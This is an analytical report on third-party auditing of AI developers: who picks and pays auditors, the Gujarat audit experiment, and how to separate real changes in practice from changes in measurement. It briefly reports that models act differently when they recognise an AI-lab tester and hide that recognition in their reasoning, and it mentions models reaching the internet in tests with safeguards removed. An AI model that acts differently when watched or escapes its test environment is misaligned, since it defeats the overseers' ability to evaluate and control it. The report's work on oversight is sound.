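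In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones do not, so an auditor reading their reasoning may see no sign that the test has affected their behaviour.

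Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Auditors often remove safeguards to learn what would happen if those safeguards failed. OpenAI has described outside cybersecurity tests, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet. These results are relevant to what the models could do, but they don't show how often customers should expect such behaviour.

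Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right about the limits of the other method, because staged tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and records of ordinary use can show whether the staged results were realistic. Few outsiders have had the access needed for both.

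### Can auditors keep up?

Sceptics think models change too quickly for audits to be of much use. METR's work in 2026 gives this view some support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ended on 16 March, but METR didn't publish the report until 19 May. METR first published its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 8 May. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

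Evaluation is also getting harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and that even a million documents are useless to auditors who can't talk to the staff.

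Amodei has given auditors another difficult task, confirming that companies are slowing down, which would require knowing about every large training run. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect undisclosed major runs only at AAL-3, which wasn't feasible when they wrote.

They argue that auditors can handle the problem of speed by examining some things more often than others. A company's safety culture and decision-making change slowly enough for a yearly or half-yearly review. A new model or a serious incident should prompt a separate review, and automated monitoring can follow day-to-day changes. METR has also shown that it can work quickly. It published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, which should help with staffing.

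This reply is convincing for company procedures but less so for models. So far, quick evaluations have mostly been narrow, while reviews of a company's whole argument have taken months. AI tools could speed up the deeper reviews, but the Hugging Face investigators found that theirs were easily misled. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and flag or downgrade the conclusion when a condition changes. Under that rule, a favourable opinion based on Opus 4.6 would have come up for review as soon as Anthropic's staff began using a more capable model.

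## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who downgrades a favourable opinion may annoy the company paying for the audit, which can hire someone else next year. The company doesn't have to ask for a lenient report, because auditors know that if developers tend to replace strict auditors, lenient ones will get most of the work.

The same conflict of interest exists in accounting, food safety and carbon offsets, where companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Some of the strongest evidence about what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor comes from industrial pollution audits in India.

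### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures a plant's pollution three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

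The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
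- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

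Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts little attention.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limits, all pollutants: auditors' share minus the share in repeat checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
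| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because in the second year 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported fewer readings within the limits at the plants they didn't choose.

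Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is less certain than the one about auditors because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

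The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or disconnected the plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers would probably also change behaviour mainly where somebody acts on the findings.

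### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat checks. One clue is that reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the accuracy bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have contributed.

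Higher pay alone was probably not enough. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. The average auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings, unless the repeat checks made that too risky.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package support one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of the readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This economic argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

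The results are harder to apply to AI because a pollution reading is unusually easy to repeat. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a numerical limit. Some findings about AI developers can also be repeated. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, or recount how many alerts the staff reviewed within an hour.

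Auditors have no unit for measuring safety culture, such as whether managers take warnings seriously, and no agreed limit to compare it with. The first team's interviews may also change how employees answer a second team. Two competent, honest auditors could disagree, so a bonus for matching the second team's opinion might reward auditors for guessing what that team will say. A second team could still check whether the first spoke to the people and read the documents that its opinion relied on.

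The small number of frontier developers also affects how often audits should be checked. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 11% chance of avoiding every check (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). An auditor with one client and one audit a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check that year. For AI, repeating part of every audit would make more sense than repeating a fifth of the audits.

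### Who pays in finance

The US reformed financial auditing differently from Gujarat. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines, but companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but this didn't become law.

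Credit ratings provide more direct evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

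Auditors also have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But that risk didn't stop the firm from approving the books. Reputation probably helps more when customers want accuracy. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

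METR did publicly reject part of Anthropic's Risk Report, but outsiders can't see which evaluators a developer decided not to invite.

### What the new rules say about independence

None of the recent American rules for AI audits takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Payment | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | Fixed fee from a central fund, later adjusted for accuracy | Repeat checks |
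| California AB 1405 | Left to the developer | Reasonable compensation allowed | Bans on conflicting interests and on auditing one's own work; limits on moving between jobs |
| California SB 813 | Left to the developer | Market rates, not conditional on the result | No operational or management dependence on the developer; yearly report on relevant funding changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer hires the auditor | Auditor must be an independent third party |
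| White House Accord | Left to the developer | No terms | Auditor should be independent, but no definition |

AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor whose financial or other interests would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. The law firm writing on Mondaq calls these standards "rigorous". That description is fair for conflicts that exist before the audit begins, but an auditor's hope of being hired again is much harder to regulate.

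Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead of those in AB 1405, so two auditors of the same developer might work under different standards. AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover much of the research that METR and others do inside AI companies.

SB 813's ban on paying for a particular result (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) has a similar weakness, because a developer doesn't need to put a condition in the contract if it can choose a different auditor next time. The bill's reference to market rates also offers little protection, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements.

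An early draft of SB 813 would have made a favourable opinion much more valuable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but developers will still hire their own auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Making audits compulsory could worsen the conflict of interest. A company that fears a bad result can decline a voluntary audit, but if the audit is compulsory, as it was in Gujarat, its easiest option may be to hire a lenient auditor.

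The White House Accord is even less specific. The National Law Review notes that it doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor or what standards apply. A company could keep its promise without outsiders learning who audited it.

Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois and California bills. Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the licensed ones.

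### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that took no money from a developer would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. OpenAI decided how long the Hugging Face investigators could stay in its offices, and its staff had to approve METR's published summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to avoid a dispute over the current one, even if nobody mentions future access.

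AB 1405 addresses part of this problem by requiring auditors to list important gaps in the evidence and access they had. But the auditor gives this report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

Confidentiality terms can also limit what an auditor tells outsiders. Earlier versions of AB 1405 generally banned auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final law has no such ban, so contracts will probably set most of the limits. The law protects an auditor's employees who tell the authorities that the auditor is breaking the law's rules, but not those who report something alarming at the developer.

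The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1405* (2025) described third-party AI audits as a recent development. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them know one another or have worked together, so a second opinion could easily come from a former colleague of the first auditor.

People also move between the organisations that write the rules, measure compliance and build the models, as some contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law have done. This isn't evidence of misconduct, and former employees can be excellent auditors because they know where problems are likely to be. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

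Under AB 1405, people working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the developer while the audit lasts. Earlier versions also barred auditors from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction. An auditor could now start job talks with the developer days after signing a favourable report. The ban would last much longer for evaluators stationed inside a company for years.

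The rule is stricter for people moving from a developer to an auditor. Someone who had significant responsibility at the developer for the subject of an audit can't work on that audit for 12 months after leaving. The state agency can adopt additional independence standards, so it could presumably bring back the waiting period for auditors who want to join a developer.

### Would assigned auditors know enough?

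The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that they know which ones understand their systems. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the auditors were already certified and used standard methods. Randomly assigning AI auditors could send a biosecurity specialist to inspect defences against hackers. A developer might also be less willing to open its systems to people it didn't choose, and could reasonably worry about security.

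These problems seem manageable. A regulator could assign auditors from a list of teams qualified in the relevant subject, and let developers object to a particular team for a documented conflict of interest or security risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to understand a client. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers, though they would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

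Repeat checks can expose incompetence as well as dishonesty. If a second team reruns an auditor's tests and gets very different results, the regulator has a reason to investigate. Ideally the second team wouldn't compete with the auditor for clients. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings never audited those plants themselves. Government testing institutes might play a similar role in AI.

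Repeat checks would help less with poor access. A second team that sees only the same selected logs will probably miss the same problems, so it would need a legal right to see more than the developer chose to show the first. If the second team then found that AI agents had escaped their test environment in runs the first auditor never mentioned, the first auditor's list of access gaps would help show whether it had overlooked the logs of those runs or never received them.

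## How can a change in practice be told from a change in measurement?

Published failure rates would probably rise if regulators replaced lenient auditors with strict ones, even if no developer changed its practices. A score can also change because researchers rewrote the questions or different companies took part. To find out whether developers changed their practices, a reader has to estimate how much of the change in the results came from each source.

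### Splitting a change into three parts

Suppose an index publishes an average score of A₁ in its first year and A₂ in its second. The calculation needs three more averages, all for the matched panel (the developers that appear in both years):

- P is the panel's average for its first-year practices under the old measuring rule.
- Q is its average for its second-year practices under the old rule.
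- R is its average for its second-year practices under the new rule.

The change in the published average is then exactly:

A₂ − A₁ = (Q − P) + (R − Q) + [(A₂ − R) − (A₁ − P)]

Q − P is the effect of changed practice, which is how far the same developers' average would have moved if the measuring rule had stayed the same. R − Q is the effect of changing that rule, which includes the questions, the definitions and how researchers collect evidence. The term in square brackets is the effect of changed membership. It compares the gap between all developers and the panel in the second year with the same gap in the first.

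In an invented example, the published average falls from 60 to 45. The panel scores 62 in the first year and 50 in the second. When researchers rescore the panel's second-year practices under the old rule, they get 66. Changes in practice therefore raised the panel's score by 4 points, and the new rule lowered it by 16. Changes in membership lowered the published average by another 3 points, because all developers together scored 2 points below the panel in the first year and 5 below it in the second. Together, these changes account for the 15-point fall in the published average, even though the panel's practices improved.

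The split between changes in practice and changes in the rule can depend on which year's practices the researchers rescore. They could instead score the first-year practices under the new rule. If that gave 47, changes in practice would have added 3 points (50 − 47) and the rule change would have subtracted 15. The results differ because the new rule gives slightly less credit for what the developers improved. Researchers who can do both calculations should publish both. If one shows an improvement and the other a decline, whether practice improved depends on which rule readers find more sensible.

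"Practice" here means whatever the index scores, which in a transparency index is disclosure, not safety.

### The same developers under both rules

A matched panel is the easiest way to correct for changed membership because the index has usually published P and R already. But it describes the industry only if the developers that left changed about as much as those that stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they had something to hide. If the two worst of ten developers stop answering questions and then become more careless, the remaining eight can still show an improvement. The panel also shrinks over the years and may eventually contain only a few of the oldest companies.

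To tell a change in practice from a change in measurement, researchers have to score the same period under both the old and new rules. This works only if the evidence they collected for the new questions also answers the old ones, and if they apply the old rule as the earlier scorers did. They can test the second condition by rescoring a few companies from the first year without looking at the original scores.

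Two scoring rules can give very different results from the same evidence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether the developers' own accounts, such as changelogs and blog posts, identified each material change. Under a strict rule, an account had to make clear what had changed and in which direction, and 64% of the changes failed. Under a lenient rule, an account only had to mention the commitment or the type of commitment, and 30% failed. If a researcher used the strict rule one year and the lenient rule the next, the reported failure rate could fall from 64% to 30% even though developers had become no more open.

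Scores also depend on the choice of questions and weights. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of AI models on 23 kinds of disclosure and gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Anthropic was among the companies that scored about 80%, but in the same year it scored 46 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the *Atlas* had used as one of its starting points.

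Researchers can apply an old rule only if they know it changed and still have the text. This is especially a problem when they judge a developer against its own safety framework, because the developer can change the rule. Zhu found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same web address or version label. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' accounts of the changes failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

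These percentages are less certain than the fact that files were replaced, because a Claude model helped with the first round of coding and no other person coded the documents independently of Zhu. Companies also differ greatly in how they document revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so the old text is easy to recover. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

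### Comparing what a law covers with what it doesn't

A law usually covers only some models or topics, so researchers can compare how scores change in the covered and uncovered groups. Suppose the average disclosure score rises from 40 to 60 on topics that a new law covers, and from 30 to 42 on other topics. The estimated effect of the law is 20 − 12 = 8 points. The subtraction also removes any increase caused by more generous scoring, provided it raised both groups' scores equally.

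The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law didn't affect the uncovered group. A developer that writes a better report for its covered models may well use the same template for the others, which would make the law's effect look too small. If the developer instead took staff away from the uncovered topics, the effect would look too large.

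Comparing developers that a law covers with those it doesn't gives weak evidence about frontier developers, because the largest ones face nearly all the laws at once. The developers outside the laws are mostly smaller or based elsewhere, and their practices may change for different reasons. The laws also took effect close together and applied to the same companies, so if disclosure rose between mid-2025 and early 2026, the EU's rules and California's SB 53 could both have contributed.

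The small number of companies also makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons between a few units that had received a treatment and 100 that hadn't. The treatment had no effect, so a standard test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five treated units and 84% with one.

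The test estimates random variation among the treated units from the differences between them. With only one treated unit, there are no such differences, so the formula sets the variation at zero and almost any gap looks significant. Researchers can borrow an estimate of the variation from the untreated units, but this works only if the treated ones vary in the same way. That assumption is doubtful if the treated unit is OpenAI and the untreated ones are small start-ups, because their scores may not vary similarly from year to year.

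Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Fifty models from five developers are closer to five observations than to fifty, because one company's policy affects all its models. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that the usual statistical approximation can be poor with few groups, even if each group is large.

Another test shuffles the labels that mark which developers a law covers. If the law covers two of five developers, there are ten possible pairs. Even if the two covered developers improve the most, a random choice would pick that pair one time in ten, so the test can't reach the usual 5% level. If the law covers all five, the test can't be used, because every developer has the same label. Zhu used this test on eight framework revisions, which allowed 56 arrangements, and couldn't distinguish an eight-point difference between two kinds of changelog from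 chance.

With so few companies, timing and wording can be better evidence than a statistical test. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. According to Zhu, this promise follows the language of California's law almost word for word, so the law very likely caused it.

### Checking against an independent series

A second data source can show whether the underlying events changed, provided that it measures nearly the same thing and the new rule didn't affect it. In *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022) compared Michigan employers' reports of work-related hospital stays with records from the state's 134 hospitals. US employers must report nearly all such stays within 24 hours. The researchers matched the two sources by the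 worker's name, the employer, the date and the type of injury.

Hospitals don't share employers' reasons for leaving out accidents. For AI, researchers could match developers' incident reports with the records of organisations whose systems AI agents broke into, to see whether developers were reporting a growing share of those break-ins.

### What happened to America's workplace injuries?

US workplace injury statistics are a well-documented case of a rule change in the middle of a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers every year about injuries and illnesses, which employers count under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Those rules changed in January 2002.

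Wiatrowski (2004), in *Occupational injury and illness*, describes changes to recording rules that pushed the injury count in both directions. Employers no longer recorded a cut closed with a butterfly bandage, because the new rules classed the bandage as first aid instead of medical treatment. But they now had to record a jab from a needle that might carry someone else's blood, even if the worker needed no treatment. They also began to measure absences in calendar days instead of working days, so a worker who was hurt on a Wednesday and came back the following Tuesday was counted as missing five days instead of three.

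The BLS treated 2002 as a series break and discouraged comparisons with earlier years. Employers had kept only one set of records, so the BLS couldn't score one year under both rules, and nobody could calculate Q in the formula above.

The number of recorded cases fell from 6.8 million in 1992 to 4.4 million in 2003. By one published estimate, changes in the recordkeeping rules account for 83% of the decline. The researchers searched the trend for points where it suddenly steepened and found two, in 1995 and 2001. They then extended the slow decline of 1992–94 to 2003, which gave a predicted fall of about 0.4 million cases. The actual fall was 2.4 million, and they attributed the other 2 million to the rule changes.

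The 83% estimate is probably too high because it rests on only three years of trend data and assumes that only the rules sped up the decline. It also covers two changes, since the researchers argue that a 1995 switch to collecting records by mail and electronically encouraged employers to leave injuries out.

The timing of the second change is also doubtful. Employers filed their reports on 2001 injuries in early 2002, so the researchers assumed they had used the 2002 rules. According to Wiatrowski, the old series ran through the 2001 data, and the new rules applied to cases that employers recorded during 2002. The drop from 5.65 million cases in 2000 to 5.22 million in 2001 therefore came too early for the new rules to have caused it, and a recession began in 2001. Only about 0.8 million of the total decline came after 2001, so the 2002 rules can explain at most a third of it, unless injuries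 would otherwise have risen.

Independent figures give conflicting evidence. Estimates of work injuries treated in hospital emergency departments hardly changed, from 3.3 million in 1996 to 3.4 million in 2003, which supports the view that employers were recording a smaller share of injuries. But those estimates leave out people who went to their own doctor.

John Ruser, who was responsible for the BLS survey for more than five years, argues in *Workers’ comp claims, OSHA reportables, and why both are dropping* (Paduda, 2018) that the long decline in reported workplace injuries was mostly real. He found that compensation claims fell almost exactly in step with the survey's figures for injuries that kept people off work for at least three days. By 2014 the American rate for those injuries had fallen to 54% of its 1998 level, and the rate for a similar group of injuries in 15 EU countries had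 fallen to 49%. American recordkeeping rules can't explain the European decline. BLS figures also show the overall American rate falling from 5.0 to 3.3 per 100 full-time workers in the decade to 2013, whereas a single change of definition should cause one drop rather than years of decline.

Ruser also points out that an undercount distorts the percentage trend only if the share of cases missed changes. A survey that misses half of all injuries every year gives the wrong total but the right percentage trend. The same applies to almost any count.

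New rules can also make a problem look much worse. After Türkiye passed a workplace safety law in 2012, recorded injuries rose from 627 per 100,000 workers that year to 2,864 in 2019, according to *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*. A safety law is unlikely to have made work more than four times as dangerous, so employers most likely reported far more of the injuries that were already happening.

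### When audits get better at finding failures

Stricter audits of AI developers could have a similar effect. Suppose auditors examine a large number of safety controls in each of two years. In the first year their methods detect 40% of the failures, and they find that 10% of the controls have failed. In the second year they detect 80% of the failures and find a rate of 20%. The reported failure rate has doubled, but dividing each rate by the share that auditors detect gives the same answer:

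0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

A quarter of the controls failed in both years, so better detection explains the whole increase.

This correction assumes that auditors never fail a control that works. If they wrongly fail a share f of the working controls and detect a share d of the real failures, the formula becomes:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

With f at 2% in both years, the true rates would be about 21% and 23%, so practice would have become slightly worse.

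The detection rate is the hardest number to get. Auditors can estimate it by planting failures and counting how many they catch. If they catch 8 of 20, their best estimate is 40%, but the 95% range runs from about 22% to 61%. A reported failure rate of 10% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 16% to 46%, which is too wide a range to show a trend. Catching 80 of 200 would narrow that range to 21–30%. The planted failures also have to be as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, auditors will overestimate their detection rate and underestimate the number of failures.

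Repeat checks on a random sample, like those in Gujarat, are another way to estimate the detection rate. The sample has to be random because an auditor who could choose the cases would choose the ones done well. The second team also has to find nearly everything the first team missed, or the first team will seem better than it is. The repeat check has to happen before the thing being checked changes, which for an AI system means preserving the exact version and its logs.

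### When some developers don't report

Suppose eight of ten developers report whether they comply with a rule, and six of the eight do. The compliance rate among those that reported is 75%. The possible rate for all ten ranges from 60%, if neither of the other two complies, to 80%, if both do. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions. Its width always equals the share of developers that didn't report.

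Suppose eight of ten developers report one year, and six of those eight comply. If all ten report the next year and seven comply, the rate among reporting developers falls from 75% to 70%. But the true share in the first year could have been anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on the two developers that didn't report, so nobody can tell whether compliance improved.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a method for working with such ranges that Charles Manski began developing in 1989. Researchers first report the range that the data alone support. They then add assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows the range. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that the silent developers are no more likely to comply than those that reported. Since 75% of the reporting developers comply, at most one of the two silent ones would, and the range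 for the first year shrinks to 60–70%. Readers who reject the assumption can still use the wider range.

Researchers for the 2025 transparency index contacted 23 companies and scored 13, of which four got the point for testing for risks before release. Among all 23, the share could be anything from 17% to 61%, because the results for the other 10 are unknown. The usual objection to such ranges is that they are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave them up for this reason.

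### When developers change because of the rule

A rule can also change what developers do without making anyone safer. A company that had planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP might cut it to 9 × 10^25 to stay below California's threshold of 10^26. Ansari notes that a company could also stay below the threshold through distillation. The number of models above the threshold would then fall, and the industry would look more cautious.

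If many developers adjust their compute to stay below the threshold, their models should cluster just under it. To test for a cluster, researchers count the models in narrow bands on either side, such as 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 and 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. They estimate how many to expect in each band from the bands further away, where developers gain little by adjusting their compute. Suppose they expect six models in each band but find ten below the threshold and two above. If each of the 12 models were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of finding ten or more below would be about 2%.

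Researchers should then repeat the test at a compute level where no law sets a threshold, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and on models that developers trained before anyone proposed the threshold. If the same pattern appears there, developers' avoidance of the threshold is probably not the cause.

Reported compute may also cluster just below a threshold because of how developers count it rather than how they train their models. Developers near a threshold can often choose a counting method that gives a lower total. If their own figures cluster below the threshold but independent measurements don't, they are probably adjusting their counts. Pollution readings in Gujarat showed this pattern under the old audit system.

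For AI models, independent figures are mostly too rough for this comparison. Even figures with Epoch AI's best grade can be off by a factor of three, which is wider than the bands in the example. Errors of that size would scatter a real cluster over several bands, so not seeing a cluster is weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the threshold. Models from one developer also shouldn't count as separate decisions, so the 2% in the example is too low if one company trained half the models.

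Developers may also improve only what earns points. An index could test for this by publishing 80 of its 100 questions and keeping a random 20 secret. If scores then rose by 15 points on the published questions and by 3 on the secret ones, most of the improvement would be limited to what companies knew would count. Companies could reasonably object to being graded on questions they have never seen, so the secret questions might work better as a check on the index than as part of anyone's score. The questions would also become harder to keep secret each time researchers asked a company for evidence.

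### A checklist for before-and-after claims

Few published claims include enough information to answer all of these questions. If the first five cannot be answered, it is safer to treat the claim as describing the reported figure rather than the developers' practices.

1. Did anyone change the definition, the questions, the scorers or the way of collecting evidence between the two dates?
2. How did the developers that appear in both periods change, and why did the others join or leave?
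3. Has anyone scored the same period under both the old rule and the new one?
4. Would the result reverse if every missing developer complied, or if none did?
5. Did auditors, monitoring tools or whistleblowers become better at finding problems?
6. Did the number of models, test runs or users grow, so that a count rose while the rate fell?
7. Which laws, deadlines and thresholds took effect around that time, and did they apply to the same companies?
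8. How many separate developers does the comparison include, regardless of the number of models?
9. Do the figures cluster just below a threshold, or did only the scored items improve?
10. Does an independent series, which the new rule couldn't have affected, show a similar change?

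## Did developers become less transparent between 2024 and 2025?

Several of the largest developers probably became less transparent, but the 17-point fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score is poor evidence of it. Almost two-thirds of that fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, and missing reports and new questions could explain much of that. Better evidence is that some companies stopped answering the researchers' requests, or withheld facts about a new model that they had disclosed about an older one.

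### What the researchers score

In 2025, 34 of the index's 100 questions covered what goes into a model, such as data and compute. Another 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered how the company distributes it and how people use it. Nine of the 34 were about compute:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the total including experiments
- how long development took
- the type and number of chips
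- who provided them
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divides its compute among teams

In 2025, the researchers rewrote most of the questions and also scored six companies that didn't submit reports. In 2024, they had scored only companies that submitted one, so xAI, which they had asked for a report but which didn't submit one, got no score. Four of the six were new to the index: xAI, the image-generation company Midjourney, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The other two, Anthropic and Mistral, had written their own reports in 2024.

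### The nine companies in both editions

Wan and colleagues don't print every 2024 score, but the missing ones follow from the changes they and the 2024 paper report.

| Company | Flagship model in 2024 | Flagship model in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | Granite 3.3 | — | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 | — | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
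| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 | — | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
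| Average of the nine | | | — | 55.33 | 49.22 | −6.11 | |

In the formula for splitting a change, the published averages are A₁ = 57.93 and A₂ = 40.69. The panel's averages are P = 55.33 and R = 49.22. The effect of changed membership is therefore:

(40.69 − 49.22) − (57.93 − 55.33) = −11.13

The other 6.11 points of the 17.24-point fall come from the panel's lower score. Nobody has published Q, the panel's 2025 score under the 2024 rules, so the exact split of those 6.11 points between changes in developers' practices and changes in measurement is unknown.

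The membership effect is large because the four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five developers that left had averaged 62.6. If the researchers had again scored only companies that submitted reports, the 2025 average would have been 54.1, and the headline fall would have been less than 4 points.

The 2025 average may still describe the industry better than the 2024 average, since it includes important developers that don't cooperate. The 2024 average was probably too high to represent the whole industry, and the industry probably didn't become 17 points less transparent in a year.

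With only nine companies, the panel's average also depends heavily on individual scores. It would have fallen by about 2 points without Mistral and by almost 11 without IBM. The median change is −6, and seven of the nine scores fell.

The average also gives IBM as much weight as OpenAI. IBM says its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, so it is hardly a frontier developer. Scores for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell by 13.5 points on average, more than twice the drop for the full panel.

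### How much did missing reports matter?

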